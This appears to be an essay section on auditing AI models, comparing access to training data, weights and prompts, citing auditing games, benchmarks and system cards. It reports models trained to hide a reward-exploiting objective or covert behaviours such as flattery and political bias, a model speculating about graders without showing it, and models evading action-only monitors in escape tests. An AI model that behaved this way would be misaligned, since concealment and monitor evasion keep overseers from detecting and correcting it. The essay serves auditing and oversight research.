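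Companies worry that auditors with full access could leak the weights. One proposal is "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any process on the model but prevents them from copying it. Another is to place evaluators inside the company. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements between using a few embedded evaluators, who have extensive access, and using many outside auditors, who are more independent but see less.

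Their experiments also suggest that some audits need only a little internal access. In a lie-detection test on four large language models, seeing one hidden layer (an intermediate stage of the model's processing) helped auditors a lot, and further access added little. More access did not always help the detector with kinds of lie it had not been trained on.

### The auditing game

The best-known comparison of auditors with different access is a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team that could only send prompts through an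 API (the interface that customers' programs use) did not.

This is good evidence that prompting can be inadequate, although four teams are a small sample and may have differed in skill. It is weaker evidence about the value of the data, since a team with both the data and the weights could have succeeded because of either one.

In a game like this, the complete data would help an auditor more than a summary would. Suppose a developer teaches a model a hidden behaviour by training it on documents that describe the behaviour, as Sheshadri and colleagues later did in work inspired by the 2025 game. A truthful summary might list "synthetic documents about AI systems". An auditor with the files could search them for an odd phrase from one of the model's answers and find a description of the behaviour.

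The teams also knew that the model contained something hidden. A real auditor doesn't know this, and has to catch harmful models without flagging harmless ones.

### Data alone, the model alone, and both

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested data access and model access separately, and counted false alarms. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, examined 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models. Eight came from published methods for secretly weakening a model's safeguards, and the other five were harmless. The harmful training data had been chosen to get past ordinary content filters.

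The auditor gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10 and repeated the audit 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm when the threshold was set to allow false alarms in 1 or 5 per cent of audits of harmless models.

| What the auditor could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
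| Prompts to the model, before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Training examples and prompts | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Training examples, prompts and the standard requests | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Training examples, prompts and requests adapted to the examples | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
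| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Prompting alone was close to useless. Reading the data alone worked much better, and adding prompts brought no further improvement. But detection rose sharply when the auditor could adapt a full set of harmful requests to what it had seen in the data. Some of the models behaved well unless a prompt had a particular feature. The auditor could learn from the training examples which feature to test for, but it still needed the model to run the test.

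The exact percentages are sensitive to small changes. The five harmless models were audited 20 times each, so a single false alarm is 1 per cent. With one set of tools that isn't in the table, the detection rate was 4.2 per cent at the stricter threshold and 59.5 per cent at the looser one. Measured by AUROC, the auditor did better with the training examples alone than with all the tools together. Some of the false alarms were reasonable, because the auditor found that harmless-looking fine-tuning had slightly weakened a model's safeguards.

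Extra effort greatly improved detection, even without extra access. Egler and colleagues had ten auditors examine each model using the training examples and prompts, then gave their reports to another auditor. This group detected 49.4 per cent with no false alarms, while one auditor with the same tools detected 5.6 per cent.

A summary of the data helped too. Auditors often read only a few examples and missed a small number of bad ones in a large dataset. When other models read every example and summarised the dataset for them, detection with examples and prompts rose from 20.3 to 43.7 per cent at the stricter threshold. But the auditor requested this summary and could check it against the examples, whereas the developer writes the EU summary and readers cannot see the data behind it.

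These were fine-tuning datasets, small enough for a model to read in full, so the experiment doesn't show that the results would carry over to a pretraining corpus.

### Getting training data out of the model

The auditors in *AuditBench* had no access to training data. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator talked to each model, usually with one extra tool, and could make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

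The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which has another model write the beginnings of many texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or altered the audited model's internal activity did less well overall, though some were very useful for particular behaviours.

Part of the reason may be that the successful tools made the models reproduce something like their training data. Text completion worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where its success rate was above 80 per cent. Another tool made models write the user's side of a conversation. When it was used on a model that had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the model began inventing users who claimed to work there. This clue led the investigator to the favouritism.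 Someone reading the training conversations could have seen the same clue.

The models that were hardest to audit had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. For these models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points. Data access might help most in such cases, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this. They also warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because each behaviour came from narrow, deliberate fine-tuning.

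### Tracing an answer back to documents

If an audit finds a worrying answer, the next step is often to ask which training documents produced it. An influence function gives the classical estimate, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. It approximates how much a model's loss on the answer would change if the developer had left one document out:

change in loss ≈ *g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document) / *n*

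Here *n* is the number of training documents. Each *g* is a gradient, a list of how much the loss on that text responds to a small change in each weight. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how those gradients change as the weights change. A positive result means that the model would have given the answer a lower probability if it had been trained without the document.

An auditor needs the weights to calculate the gradients and the data to know which documents to try. The calculation is also enormous, since *H* would have about 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this approach intractable at the size it studies. Its alternative uses the model's internal activity to turn the answer into a list of numbers, then retrieves the training passages with the most similar lists. This takes much less computation, but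 it only finds passages that resemble the answer and doesn't estimate what would happen if they were missing.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches an index of the training data for runs of words that exactly match a model's answer, then displays the documents that contain them. It needs the complete corpus and the answer, but not the model's weights. An exact match can quickly expose a copied passage, but it can't show that a particular document caused the answer, because the same words may appear in many places or the model may have put them together itself.

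In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether such tools find the document that supports an answer or just one on the same subject. They trained models on invented encyclopedia articles, and the collection included decoys on the same topic that lacked the crucial fact. Combining text search with evidence from the model's internal activity usually worked better than text search alone.

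Different tracing methods can disagree about the same answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and found that even methods of the same type agreed only moderately in how they scored the training data. An auditor who used one of them to attribute an answer to a particular source would want to check the result. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows how to do this for fine-tuning, by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining the model, and seeing whether the behaviour becomes weaker. Repeating a frontier pretraining run to do the same check would be prohibitively expensive.

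Developers may trace a model's behavior to particular training examples and still not know how to describe those examples on a data card. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used approximate influence functions to find examples that made models more or less misaligned. Training on the selected examples had the expected effect, but the researchers could not establish what the harmful ones had in common. How wrong and how assertive an example was gave some indication of its effect, but filtering by those qualities worked less well than filtering by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models. A general description of the dataset would have omitted the property that made the examples harmful, because nobody had identified it.

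### What the model cannot reveal

Auditors can answer some questions only from the data or the company's files, however good the tools for examining models become. A model's weights contain no contracts or consent forms. If a model recites a novel, an auditor has strong evidence that the developer trained on it, but does not know where the copy came from. The court in the Anthropic case treated a scan of a purchased book differently from a pirated download, but models trained on the two copies could be identical if the text was the same.

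A model may also do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model would answer 60 per cent of them correctly if it had seen none of them. If 200 of the questions were in its training data and it gets 95 per cent of those right, it answers 190 of them and 480 of the other 800 correctly, for a score of 67 per cent. An auditor who knows which 200 questions overlap can leave them out and recover the 60 per cent figure, which can't be worked out from the score alone.

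Overlap between training data and safety tests can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model that has memorised answers to questions about dangerous biology may score above its real capability. One that has trained on published scenarios about deception may have learned to give the approved answers to those scenarios but still behave badly in new ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a correction about the model's training data. Anthropic had originally stated that it trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, but it had mixed the public training and test questions together and trained on material from both. The original chart showed scores on the public test set, so Anthropic replaced them with scores from a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

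It is reassuring that the company noticed the mistake and published a correction, but the mistake shows that a developer with all the records can still misreport a simple fact about overlap. A large gap between the public and semi-private scores could have led an outsider to suspect overlap, but differences in difficulty could also produce a gap. A search of the training data would answer the question more directly.

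### What only the company can supply

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, describes the training data in part of one page. It mentions public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, along with deduplication and filtering. The assessment of the model's behaviour fills dozens of pages. Its methods included a review of training data, conversations with the model, analysis of its internal activity, outside tests and reports from staff who had used it.

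Anthropic also screened a significant fraction of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. The most worrying trend it found was that the model increasingly speculated about how graders would judge its work. Analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it did so without writing the speculation down in a small but not negligible share of the training tasks. The speculation did not lead to more bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests. A description of the pretraining corpus could not have contained any of this evidence.

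An October 2026 review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, bears on how much a regulator should trust the company's own reading of such evidence. METR examined part of Anthropic's risk report, in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It did not think the report's methods would reliably detect a higher risk.

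METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. METR needed to see how the monitoring performed to make that judgement, and even a perfect record of the training data would not have helped.

After something goes wrong, investigators need company records besides those on the training data. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To find out why, the bank has to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, which product information it could look up, and who approved any late changes. The training data might have nothing to do with the mistake, since the bank could have connected the chatbot to an outdated product list.

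### What if models become harder to monitor?

Many safeguards rely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this method is becoming less dependable. The most advanced models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what that reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated tests where the institute told models to escape from a weakly secured environment, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

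If auditors learn less from a model's behaviour, they have more reason to look at how it was made. Some training records would then become more important, especially the log of training interventions that Apollo Research wants developers to keep. That log could show whether a developer had trained a model in a way that taught it to hide suspicious reasoning, which a list of pretraining sources wouldn't show.

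The finding is a stronger argument for access to the model's internals. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8, it found internal signs that the model suspected it was being tested. Anthropic suppressed those signs and reran the tests, which had moderate effects on the model's behavior. Someone with only the data could not have done that experiment. The institute also cautions that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, so auditors cannot assume that internal analysis will make up for its loss.

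A record of the corpus could still help an auditor design the next test. If it showed that the model had trained on descriptions of the monitor or the test scenarios, the auditor would have good reason to write new scenarios.
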